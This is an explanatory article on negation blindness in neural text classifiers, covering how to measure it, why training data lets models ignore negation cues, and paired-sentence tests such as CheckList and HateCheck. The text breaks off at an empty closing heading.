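# Negation blindness in neural text classifiers and what attribution methods show about it

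## What negation blindness is and how to measure it

Negation blindness is the failure of a language-processing system to change its output enough when a text negates a word the system relies on. Suppose a text classifier, a program that assigns documents to classes, screens psychiatric notes for risk. One note contains the sentence "the patient has suicidal thoughts", and an otherwise identical note contains "the patient denies suicidal thoughts". The classifier flags both as high risk, with almost the same confidence. Two such notes form a minimal pair because they differ only in whether they negate the keyword, a word strongly associated with one class.

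*A Novel Technique to Identify Intimate Partner Violence in a Hospital Setting* describes this error in a search of hospital records. The search relied on lists of terms, so it wrongly counted patients who had denied any history of partner violence, because their notes contained those terms. Its developers had to add a separate step to catch the denials. A neural classifier instead learns from examples, and could in principle learn how "denies" changes the meaning of the words after it. It may learn this fully, partly or hardly at all, so negation blindness comes in degrees.

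Denials and absences are common in clinical writing. Van Es, Reteig and colleagues (2023) analysed 5,365 Dutch medical records in *Negation detection in Dutch clinical texts*. Annotators had marked 1,748 of the 12,419 medical terms in these records as negated, about one in seven. An earlier estimate they cite is more than half for some kinds of clinical text.

### How a classifier turns words into a probability

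The simplest kind of classifier adds up evidence. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) classify a film review using six features, including the number of positive words, the number of negative words and whether the word "no" occurs. Training gives each feature a weight. A positive word adds 2.5, a negative word subtracts 5.0, and the presence of "no" subtracts 1.2. The weighted features and a constant sum to a score, or logit, of 0.833. The score can be any real number, so the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts it to a probability, here 0.70. Since this exceeds the usual threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the review positive.

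In this scheme, "no" lowers a review's score by 1.2 points wherever it appears. The deduction is the same in "no surprises" and "no weak scenes", although the first is a complaint and the second is praise. A sum of separate weights has no term for the effect of "no" on the word that follows it.

Neural classifiers built on a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can represent how a negation cue affects a keyword. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the steps for BERT, an early and much-studied transformer. BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of 768 numbers, and passes the vectors through twelve layers that revise them using attention. For each token, attention compares its vector with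 those of all the tokens in the text, turns the comparisons into weights, and mixes in information from the other tokens in those proportions. The vector for "suicidal" can therefore be different after "denies" than after "has". Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so a cue that follows the keyword, as in "suicidal intent was ruled out", can also change its vector.

A marker token at the start collects information from the whole text in the same way. The marker's final vector goes into a small classifier, called the head, which computes a score for each class much as in the film-review example.

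Developers rarely train all of this from scratch. They start with a pretrained model, which has learned from very large amounts of ordinary text by predicting hidden words (BERT's training selected 15% of the tokens for this). They then add the head and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of their own task, such as notes that clinicians have marked high or low risk. Fine-tuning often changes the pretrained layers only slightly. Developers can also prompt a large language model for the label, without adding a head.

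Attention allows "denies" to change the effect of "suicidal", but whether it does depends on the weights the model learns in training.

### Cue and scope

A negation cue is a word, phrase or affix that negates, such as "not", "without", "no longer" or the "un-" in "unharmed". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, list 214 English cues, of which 167 are affixal, 36 are single words and 11 are phrases. Clinical writing uses a narrower range. *Negated bio-events* cites a count by Mutalik and colleagues in 40 medical documents, where four cues made up almost 93% of the negations: "no" (49%), "denies" or "denied" (21%), "not" (13%) and "without" (10%).

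The remaining few per cent can be hard to recognise. Van Es and colleagues found that Dutch clinicians put a minus sign after a symptom to record its absence, but the same character also serves as a hyphen. *Adverse Event Extraction from Discharge Summaries* (Guellil, Andres and colleagues, 2025) also counts the acronym NAD, "nothing abnormal discovered", as a negation in its annotation rules. A classifier that handles "no" well may still miss these forms.

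Scope is the part of the sentence that the cue applies to. *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) defines it as the area whose truth value the cue reverses. In "no fracture, but severe bleeding", the scope of "no" covers the fracture and ends at "but", so the patient is bleeding. In "She slipped but did not fall", an example from Guellil and colleagues, the scope begins after "but", so only the fall is negated. Nearness to the cue is a poor guide to what is negated. "No further investigation of weight loss" negates the investigation but not the weight loss.

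Linguists define the scope of negation differently. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) describes an annotation scheme that includes the subject of the sentence in the scope, while another scheme leaves it out. These differences rarely matter for a risk classifier, because the practical question is whether the keyword lies inside the scope.

Simple software gets negation wrong often enough to affect research data. *Before the Labels* (2026) compares two ways of finding negation in 15,585 passages about suicidality. One matches seven cue words anywhere in a window of three sentences. The other uses ConText, a rule-based algorithm that estimates scope. The two agree on 92.1% of passages, but mostly on those where neither found negation. Word matching flagged 6.3% of the passages and ConText 7.6%, which implies that both methods flagged only about 3%,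 fewer than half of the passages that either one flagged. ConText also has a weakness in its default scope rule. *ContextD* explains that the scope of a cue that precedes a term runs to the end of the sentence unless a word such as "but" ends it earlier.

### Negation that raises the risk

Negating a keyword can lower or raise the risk that a report describes, depending on the keyword. "No injuries" lowers the risk because injuries are bad, while "no pulse" and "the alarm did not sound" raise it because a pulse and a working alarm are good.

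Emergency calls are a real example of how much a single "not" can matter. *Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest* examined ambulance calls in one English region over the year to June 2014, including 184 patients in cardiac arrest. The odds that the human call handler recognised the arrest were 3.76 times as high when the call included "not breathing" as when it did not. For "breathing", the ratio was 0.29, meaning the odds of recognition were lower when the call included that word. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes a classifier that processes call transcripts to flag cardiac arrests and was tested on calls to Copenhagen's dispatch centre. A classifier of that sort would miss emergencies if it were blind to the "not" in "not breathing", whereas blindness to the "denies" in "denies suicidal thoughts" produces false alarms.

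Deleting every negated term before classification would therefore be a mistake. The partner-violence search could safely discard negated terms because its terms all named the harm itself. *CSI-OMIM*, a search tool for genetic syndromes, needed a finer rule. It treats a phrase with "no" as a negation only if the phrase names a pathology, as in "no dysarthria" (no slurred speech), so an absent function or body part still counts as a finding.

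### The share of effect retained

To say how blind a classifier is, one needs a third text beside the minimal pair, with the keyword absent. The share of effect retained is then

(score negated − score with the keyword absent) ÷ (score affirmed − score with the keyword absent).

Suppose the note scores 3.0 when it affirms suicidal thoughts, −1.0 when it does not mention them, and 2.6 when it denies them. The keyword raises the score by 4.0 when affirmed and by 3.6 when negated, so the share of its effect that remains under negation is 3.6 ÷ 4.0, or 0.9. A share of 1 means complete blindness, 0 means the negation cancelled the effect, and a negative value means it reversed the effect. The share exceeds 1 if the denial scores higher than the affirmation. This is a simple measure adopted for this text, and studies of negation report various others.

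The measure uses scores because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. If a classifier gives 8.0 to the affirmed text, 4.0 to the negated text and −1.0 to the text without the keyword, negation has removed almost half of the keyword's effect, and the share that remains is 0.56. The corresponding probabilities are 0.9997, 0.982 and 0.27, which give a share of 0.98 and look like near-total blindness. The labels would show no difference, because both the affirmed and negated texts are labelled "high risk". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) makes a related distinction for language models, whose internal scores can respond to a negation while the answer stays wrong.

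The result also depends on the third text, the note without the keyword. If that note had scored 1.0 instead of −1.0, the share in the first example would have been 0.8. Investigators can create this note by deleting the whole sentence or replacing the keyword with a harmless phrase, but they should use the same method throughout. If a keyword barely changes the score even when affirmed, the share's denominator is close to zero and its value means little.

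The best share is not always 0. With "pulse" as the keyword, a good classifier might give −2.0 to "has a pulse", 0 to a text that does not mention it and 3.0 to "has no pulse". The share is then −1.5, and the task requires this reversal. The right value is harder to determine for "denies suicidal thoughts". *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, which pools earlier studies, reports that suicidal ideation has a sensitivity of 41% for suicide, so well over half of the people who died by suicide had no ideation on record. Because a recorded denial does not establish safety, a cautious developer might accept a share somewhat above 0. A share of 0.9 is hard to justify, since it means the classifier scores the denial almost the same as the admission.

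### Three different failures

A classifier can mishandle negation by ignoring the cue, by reacting to it anywhere in the text, or by misidentifying which words it negates. The share of effect retained detects the first error but, on its own, can miss the other two.

A fair test needs control texts in which the cue negates something other than the condition being classified. Without them, a classifier that subtracts 4.0 points whenever "denies" appears would look perfect on the suicidality pair, where its score would fall from 3.0 to −1.0 and the share would be 0. But its score would also fall to −1.0 on "the patient has suicidal thoughts and denies alcohol use", and it would miss a patient at risk. Westhelle and Moreira's *NegNLI-BR* is a Portuguese benchmark built on this principle, separating negations that change the right answer from negations that do not.

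A scope error is subtler, because the classifier links the cue to nearby words but picks the wrong ones. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* reports that a rule-based tool read "No improvement of the tumor" as "No tumor". The opposite error is to end the scope too early, as when a classifier reading "denies drug use, alcohol use and partner violence" negates drug use but not partner violence. Moving the cue helps to tell the failures apart. If adding "The patient does not smoke" as a separate sentence lowers the score, the classifier is reacting to the cue wherever it appears. If only a cue in the same sentence lowers the score, a scope error is more likely.

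The error counts of van Es and colleagues suggest how such mistakes vary with the method. Their systems judged whether a given medical term was negated, a narrower task than rating risk. The rule-based system wrongly marked 331 terms as negated. Reviewers attributed 136 of these errors to a scope that ran on too far and 119 to a cue that belonged to a neighbouring term. A fine-tuned transformer made only 85 such errors. None involved an overlong scope, but 32 came from a neighbouring term's cue, the most common cause of its false positives. The reviewers agreed only moderately on how to sort the errors, so the exact split is uncertain. Even so, the transformer had clearly learned a good deal about where negation stops.

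The term "negation blindness" also describes problems in language models. *Negation* (2025) uses it, along with "NO syndrome", for their general difficulty with negation. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, apply it to models that answer a question correctly and then give the same answer to its negation.

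## Why training can teach a model the keyword and not the negation

A classifier that adds up one weight per word cannot get negation right in general, however much data it trains on. Take four one-line reviews: "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad". Let g, b and n be the weights of "good", "bad" and "not", and let c be the constant that the classifier adds to every text. If positive reviews must score above 0 and negative ones below it, the weights have to meet four conditions:

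- "good" is positive: c + g > 0
- "bad" is negative: c + b < 0
- "not good" is negative: c + n + g < 0
- "not bad" is positive: c + n + b > 0

An additive classifier can get three of the four reviews ("good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad") right, but not all four, because it adds the same number n to the score whenever "not" appears. To move "good" from above 0 to below it, n must be negative, but to move "bad" from below 0 to above it, n must be positive.

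The same problem arises in risk reports, where "not" should lower the risk score in "the worker was not injured" but raise it in "the alarm did not sound". Suppose a classifier gives "injured" a weight of 2, the sounding alarm −2 and "not" −2, and ignores all other words. "Not injured" then scores 0, so the share of effect retained is 0 and the classifier appears to handle negation perfectly. But an alarm that did not sound scores −4, while one that did scores −2, so the classifier wrongly rates the silent alarm as safer.

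The classifier could handle negation with one weight per cue if writers used "no" only for harms and "not" only for failed safeguards. Negation in reviews is almost this regular. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, counted negations in reviews of restaurants, hotels, films, products and scientific papers. In negative reviews, a negation came directly before a positive word ("not clean") far more often than before a negative one, about 20 times as often in the reviews of papers. Their BERT classifiers judged 88.6% of the sentences with a negation in negative reviews to be negative. A single negative weight on "not" therefore works most of the time, failing in a few cases such as "not bad".

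This may be why early developers disagreed about whether negation needed special treatment. *Fast and accurate sentiment classification using an enhanced Naive Bayes model* (2013) describes a common workaround in which software adds "not_" to the words after a negation, so that "not_good" becomes a new word with its own weight. It reports a significant gain in accuracy from this step, but *Thumbs up?*, an early study of 1,400 film reviews, reports that removing a similar tag made almost no difference. The workaround also has a drawback, because nothing the classifier learns about "good" carries over to "not_good".

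### What a transformer can represent

Transformers do not face this limit. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single-layer transformer cannot be an additive model, apart from trivial cases. Attention weights always sum to 1, so attention takes an average. Suppose a text contains only the word "injured", written once, twice or three times. An additive classifier's score rises by the same amount with each repeat, but the transformer averages identical vectors and gives the same score every time. The proof leaves out information about word order, but Leemann and colleagues reached the same conclusion in experiments with practical models.

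Words in a transformer always affect each other, but not necessarily in the way negation requires. If a model only averaged one fixed number per word, with "good" positive and "bad" negative, "not good" could come out negative only if "not" were negative. "Not bad" would then average two negative numbers and come out negative too. Transformers avoid this problem because every layer averages vectors and passes the result through a nonlinear step, which gives them enough capacity to compute that "not" reverses what follows.

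The additive argument does not explain why a fine-tuned transformer would give "denies suicidal thoughts" almost the same score as "has suicidal thoughts". The cause must lie in what training rewarded, in the data, or in the processing around the network.

### How little reading the negation can pay

In an invented set of 1,000 reports, 100 contain the keyword. Of these, 80 affirm it, and 70 of those are high-risk. The other 20 negate it, and only 2 of those are high-risk. Another 45 high-risk reports are among the 900 without the keyword, for a total of 117 high-risk reports. The table compares three rules.

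| Rule | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Accuracy on the 20 negated | High-risk reports found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 88.3% | 90% | 0 of 117 |
| Flag every report with the keyword | 92.7% | 10% | 72 of 117 |
| Flag only affirmed keywords | 94.3% | 90% | 70 of 117 |

Learning the keyword adds 4.4 percentage points of accuracy, and learning the negation adds another 1.6. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see two good classifiers, although the one that learned only the keyword is wrong on nine out of ten denials. In a test set of 200 such reports, about four would contain a negated keyword, and the two classifiers would differ by about three correct answers. The keyword-only classifier also finds two more high-risk reports, so a developer who most wanted to avoid missing anyone at high risk might prefer it.

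Training reduces a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, rather than maximising accuracy directly. A model that used only the overall rate of high risk in these reports would have an average loss of 0.361. Also using the presence of the keyword lowers this to 0.238, and using whether the text negates the keyword lowers it further, to 0.215. The keyword therefore reduces the loss by more than five times as much as the negation does. Because the negation still reduces the loss, a model trained for long enough on plenty of such reports should eventually learn it. In practice, developers often stop training once results on held-out texts level off, and 20 negated reports in 1,000 hardly affect those results.

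There is also evidence that networks learn simple patterns first. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built copies of a text dataset that kept only interactions among at most a chosen number of words. Their transformers stopped improving on interactions among few words while still learning those among many. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes the same order of learning in language models more generally. Because the link between a keyword and a class involves one word and its reversal by a negation cue involves at least two, one would expect the model to learn the reversal later.

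That expectation goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Rende and colleagues studied models learning to predict text, whereas a risk classifier learns labels. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, tested label learning with LSTMs, an older network design, on artificial strings of 7 to 15 symbols. The networks quickly learned functions whose answer depends on few of the symbols. When changing almost any symbol flipped the answer, they did barely better than chance after 100,000 training steps. A single negation is much easier than that, but a chain such as "did not deny having no plan" is closer, since each added cue flips the meaning again.

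*Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, and only seem to favour simple ones because simple patterns happen to be frequent. In the invented reports, both explanations lead to the same prediction, since the keyword is both simpler and more common than its negation. Their predictions would differ if negated keywords became as common as affirmed ones.

### Negation in common training data

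Negation was rare in many of the corpora used to train and test classifiers, and a model could often ignore it and still answer correctly. Much of this evidence concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) ran an automatic detector of negation cues over three inference corpora and several kinds of ordinary English. Between 22.6% and 29.9% of sentences in reviews, conversations and books contained a negation. Only 1.19% did in SNLI, a large inference corpus built on photo captions, since captions describe what a picture shows. The figure was 7.16% for RTE, a small collection, and 22.63% for MNLI, which draws on ten genres.

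In a manual check of 100 negated examples from each corpus, removing the negation would not have changed the right answer in 76% of the RTE examples, 52% of those from MNLI and 48% of those from SNLI. For example, a man "with no shirt on" who performs with a baton is doing things with a baton whether or not he is wearing a shirt.

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, counted negation in eight more corpora, built for other tasks. In seven of them, 0.8% to 16% of sentences contained negation. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on each corpus and compared its results where the negation mattered with those where it did not. Results for four of the corpora appear below as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms.

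| Corpus and task | Sentences with negation | Negations one can ignore | F1 when it can be ignored | F1 when it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film-review sentiment | 16.0% | 63% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| CommonsenseQA, multiple choice | 14.5% | 45.1% | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| QQP, duplicate questions | 8.1% | 97.4% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| QNLI, does a text answer a question | 8.7% | 97.7% | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The weakness does not show in the usual summary figure, as in the invented reports. RoBERTa scored 0.94 on SST-2 sentences without negation and 0.93 on those with it, which would give a developer no cause for concern. Some of the drops in the table are based on very few examples. The QNLI figure of 0.67, for instance, comes from about 20. Negations that can be ignored also explain only part of the pattern, because the drop was about as large for CommonsenseQA, where fewer than half of the negations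 could be ignored, as for QQP, where nearly all could.

Clinical text may be better for teaching a model negation. Van Es and colleagues found that about one in seven medical terms in their Dutch records was negated, so a model fine-tuned on such records is trained on many examples of negation. Whether it learns from them depends on how often the negation changes the label. If a label covers a whole note, and the rest of the note is enough to determine it, the model can ignore the negation and still predict the label correctly.

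### When the cue itself predicts the label

Training data can also teach a model to react to a negation word wherever it appears. To build SNLI, crowd workers wrote three sentences for each caption: one that the caption entailed, one that it contradicted and one that it left open. Negating something is a quick way to write a contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) cite a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, for which a worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". They found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. A simple classifier given only the worker's sentence, without the caption, chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

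Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common label on six. The gain was largest on SNLI, where their model reached 69% accuracy. In the SNLI sample they examined, all 52 examples with "Nobody" were labeled contradiction, as were 84% of those with "no". Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the full SNLI training set, all in contradictions.

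Success without the premise shows only that the shortcut is available, but two further results suggest that many models given both sentences used it. Gururangan and colleagues retrained three leading inference models of the time and split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis alone gave away the answer. The best model was right on 93.4% of the easy examples and 72.7% of the hard ones. Wallace and others tested the shortcut more directly by attaching negation words to SNLI hypotheses, in an experiment cited by Hossain and colleagues in their 2020 paper. Accuracy fell almost to zero where the right answer was entailment or neutral.

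Blindness to a negation cue and overreaction to it can thus have the same cause, since training mostly rewards the model for relying on single words. In a hospital, "denies" might get a negative weight because it appears in low-risk patients' notes. It could equally get a positive weight if clinicians ask about suicide mainly when they are already worried and then write down the denial.

Deleting the examples that contain a give-away word does not fix the data. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if the contradictions containing "no" were removed, the word would occur mostly in the other two classes and become a clue to those. They suggest balancing each cue across the labels. Having a language model write the data does not solve the problem by itself either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found give-away words in the output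 of GPT-4, Llama and Mistral too.

### Negations that never reach the network

Sometimes a network cannot learn negation because an earlier processing step has removed it. Many text-processing pipelines delete stop words, which are frequent words such as "the" and "of" that carry little meaning alone. If the list includes "no" and "not", "no injuries" and "injuries" become the same input, and the share of effect retained is exactly 1 for any network. Stripping punctuation also removes the minus sign that Dutch clinicians use for an absent symptom. Inspecting the text as it enters the model can reveal these problems in a few minutes, and should come before any theory about attention.

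Truncation has a similar effect on some texts. If a model's length limit cuts a text between "suicidal ideation" and "was ruled out", only the keyword remains. These limits can be short. For example, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, cut film reviews to 25 words for their smaller networks. Splitting a long report into passages can also separate a negation cue from its keyword.

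The choice of training texts also matters. *GPT-HATECHECK* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) lists keyword-based sampling among the known biases of hate-speech datasets, because it favours explicit hate. Its effect on negation depends on which class the developer collects by keyword. Suppose a developer searches the 1,000 invented reports for high-risk examples that contain the keyword, finds 72, and adds 72 low-risk reports that don't contain it. Flagging the keyword is then 100% accurate in training. The set contains only two denials, both labelled high risk, so reading the negation would make the classifier slightly less accurate on it. If the developer had instead kept all 100 reports with the keyword, 18 of the 28 low-risk ones would have been denials, and the negation would have been the best clue available.

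Word vectors are a less likely cause. Methods that learn them from surrounding words often give opposites similar vectors, because people use opposites in the same contexts. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note this for "good" and "bad". "Admits" and "denies" probably have similar vectors too, since either can come before "suicidal thoughts". A classifier that starts with nearly identical vectors has to learn the difference from the labels. Transformers revise their vectors in context, so for them the similarity is at most a poor starting point.

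### Whether enough varied data would solve it

Most of these causes lie in the data, which suggests that better data would remove the problem, and the invented reports support that view. Suppose that 50 of the 100 keyword reports affirm the keyword and 50 negate it, with 44 and 5 high-risk reports respectively, so that the high-risk rates stay about the same. Flagging every report with the keyword is then right for 49 of the 100, flagging none is right for 51, and reading the negation is right for 89. The keyword is useless without the negation cue, so a model can greatly reduce its training error by learning to combine the two.

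Some experiments with real models support this explanation. *ScoNe* (2023) reports that BERT, after fine-tuning on SNLI and MNLI, failed on inference examples where negation reverses the answer, but succeeded after further fine-tuning on such examples. A larger amount of ordinary text seems to have helped less. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) found that larger models of that period did little better on most negation-focused inference tests, though models have changed greatly since.

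In a 2020 study, Hossain and colleagues wrote 1,500 new negated pairs from each of three corpora, added 70% of them to the training data and tested on the rest. Accuracy on the RTE pairs rose from about 60% to between 84% and 88%, but much of that gain may reflect the mix of labels, since a model that always answered "no entailment" would have scored about 79% on the new RTE pairs as a whole. On MNLI, accuracy rose only from 64% to between 66% and 70%, and Hossain and colleagues suggest that transformers may be unable to learn the intricacies of negation in such varied text. That conclusion seems too strong, because they added only about 1,050 pairs to a corpus of more than 400,000. However, the small share of new pairs cannot fully explain the result, since the same number raised accuracy by more than 20 points on SNLI, which is an even larger corpus.

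A better test would change only the training data. Researchers could fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on equally large sets of reports in which 2%, 10% or 50% of the keywords are negated, keeping the risk rates the same. Separately, they could vary the number of different negation cues, the distance between cue and keyword, and whether negation lowers or raises the risk. They would measure the share of effect retained for cues and keywords that never occurred together in training, using controls in which the cue negates something else.

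If data is the whole explanation, the share should approach the right value for these new combinations as negations become more common and varied. If it improves only for combinations from the training set, the model has memorised phrases. If it stays far from the right value even when half the keywords are negated, the cause may be attention patterns set during pretraining. Comparing the model with the same network trained from scratch would help test this.

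## Paired-sentence tests of sentiment and hate-speech classifiers

Functional testing, a method from software engineering, can show how a classifier handles negation without access to its training data or weights. The tester writes short texts with indisputable labels, groups them into sets that each test one ability, and counts the classifier's errors. Many sets come in contrasting versions, so that a classifier relying on a keyword passes one version and fails the other.

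In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general procedure called CheckList. A user can write a template such as "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]", and the software fills the slots with every combination of words from prepared lists. This produces hundreds of negative sentences like "I didn't love the food". The variety matters because a model may classify sentences with "didn't" correctly but fail on those with "can't say I".

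### Sentiment classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon in November 2019, and got similar results when they tested them again the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on film reviews from SST-2. The table gives the percentage of cases each system got wrong.

| Test and example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
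|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain opinion: "That cabin crew is extraordinary" | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Negated criticism: "The food is not poor" | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Criticism negated at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Praise far from its cue: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
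| Plain fact: "That is a private aircraft" | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| Negated fact: "This aircraft is not private" | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |

All five systems made few mistakes on plain opinions, which suggests they could classify the sentiment words themselves. Most of them failed when the negation came after the sentiment word or several words before it. RoBERTa did far better than the others, although it was trained on film reviews and the test sentences were about airlines. The commercial services handled negation no better than the other systems.

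The last two rows need careful reading because BERT and RoBERTa had learned only two labels, positive and negative, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted a probability between one third and two thirds as neutral. Both models therefore failed on neutral facts with or without a negation, so their scores of 98.4 and 95.4 don't show how they handle "not". The commercial services recognised neutral facts and began to fail only when "not" appeared. Amazon's error rate rose from 4.8% to 74.2%. The most likely reason is that the services treated "not" itself as a sign of a bad review, a shortcut one would expect them to learn from reviews in which negation mostly accompanies complaints.

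This makes the other rows harder to interpret. A classifier that labels "The food is not poor" negative may have ignored "not" and reacted to "poor", or it may have treated both words as negative. Negated praise such as "I didn't love the food" separates the two explanations, because a classifier gets it wrong if it ignores the negation but right if it treats every negation as negative. Google's service failed on 76.4% of such sentences, so it must often have given the negation too little weight. It also got 39.6% of the negated facts wrong, so one system can probably make both mistakes.

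A second CheckList task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, also shows the need for contrasting cases. RoBERTa never treated questions about becoming "a biased person" and "a person who is not biased" as equivalent. But it failed on 88.6% of pairs in which the negation produces a paraphrase, such as "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative". A model that answered "different" whenever only one question contained "not" would pass every case in the first test but none in the second.

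None of this was visible in the ordinary test data, where BERT was right on 91.5% of the SST-2 sentences that contain a negation and RoBERTa on 93.9%. Testers may also not think to check for it. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to look for faults in a BERT model that detects duplicate questions, and the six who received no list of abilities to test did not test negation. A Microsoft team that already had an in-house benchmark for negation reported that a five-hour CheckList session tested the ability much more thoroughly.

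### Negated hate

Hate-speech detection is closer to screening risk reports, since a classifier looks for alarming content and a negation can make that content harmless. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HATECHECK*, a set of functional tests for this task. They chose 29 abilities to test, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts. The other eleven contain harmless texts that resemble them, each written to contrast with a hateful text while differing from it as little as possible.

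Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 cases, and five trained annotators labelled each one. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. The researchers removed the remaining 22, along with every case from the same templates, which left 3,728. High agreement matters because people often disagree about what counts as hateful, and a classifier's "error" on a debatable text would be weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier.

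Two of the tests concern negation. One has 133 harmless cases that negate a hateful statement, such as "No [group] deserves to die". The other has 140 hateful cases that negate a positive statement, such as "[group] lives do not matter". Röttger and colleagues ran them on four systems:

- two copies of BERT, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tweets, which other researchers had published under the lead authors Davidson and Founta
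- Perspective, a moderation service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, in December 2020
- SiftNinja, a commercial filter from the company Two Hat, in January 2021

On negated hate, the two BERT models were right in 12.8% and 12.0% of cases, and Perspective in 3.8% (5 of 133). SiftNinja was right in 96.2%, but this doesn't show that it handles negation, because it labeled almost everything harmless, including 95.5% of direct threats.

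The table shows the percentage of texts each system flagged as hateful, calculated from the accuracy figures. A perfect system would have 0 in the first and third rows and 100 in the other two.

| Type of text | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention: "I live with two [group]" | 79.4 | 41.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Threat: "We should get rid of [group] once and for all" | 91.4 | 83.6 | 100.0 | 2.1 |
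| Negated hate: "No [group] deserves to die" | 87.2 | 88.0 | 96.2 | 3.8 |
| Negated positive statement: "[group] lives do not matter" | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |

The neutral mentions serve the same purpose as the third text, the one without the keyword, in the share of effect retained. The Davidson model flagged 79.4% of them, so it was reacting largely to the name of the group, and its failure on negated hate is weak evidence about how it handles negation. Perspective's failure is clearer evidence, because it let most neutral mentions through but flagged nearly all the negated hate. Something in the hostile wording must have triggered it, and the negation did not undo the effect.

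Perspective could have scored 96.4% on negated positive statements without understanding the negation. A system that treated negation words near a group's name as a sign of hate would correctly flag "[group] lives do not matter", but would also wrongly flag "No [group] deserves to die". HateCheck lacks the control needed to test whether Perspective did this, a set of harmless sentences such as "[group] do not live here", in which the negated statement is neutral.

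Testing negation in both directions exposes systems that favor one answer. Average accuracy on the two negation tests was 48.9% for the Davidson model, 36.4% for the Founta model, 50.1% for Perspective and 49.6% for SiftNinja. A system that gave the same answer to every text would average 50%. None of the four did meaningfully better than that, although Perspective scored very well on one test and SiftNinja on the other.

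These figures count labels, with a cut-off of 50% for Perspective, so one cannot use them to calculate the share of effect retained. In an earlier test that looked at scores, University of Washington engineers found that Perspective did not give low toxicity scores to negated versions of abusive phrases, according to UW ECE's news report *UW Security Researchers Show that Google’s AI Platform for Defeating Internet Trolls* (2017).

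### The same test in ten more languages

In *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK*, Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) wrote 36,582 test cases in ten languages, with native speakers adapting the English sentences. They fine-tuned XLM-T, a multilingual transformer, on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets, then tested it. For the other seven languages, the model had to apply what it had learned from these three.

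The classifier correctly labeled between 10.0% (Hindi) and 43.6% (Mandarin) of statements that negate hate. For hateful statements made by negating a positive one, its accuracy ranged from 65.0% (Polish) to 89.3% (Arabic). Fine-tuning on a language did not clearly help with negated hate, since the classifier was fine-tuned on Portuguese but scored 19.3% in it, lower than in German or French.

The model showed almost no sensitivity to negation in nearly every language. Its score on negated hate was four times as high in Mandarin as in Hindi, but averaging the two tests removes most of that gap, because languages with low scores on negated hate tend to have high scores on the other test. The averages are 49% for Hindi, 49% for German, 54% for Arabic and 58% for Mandarin. The model flagged every kind of harmless text more often in Hindi than in Mandarin, including about half of the neutral mentions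 of a group, compared with a fifth in Mandarin.

### What causes the failures

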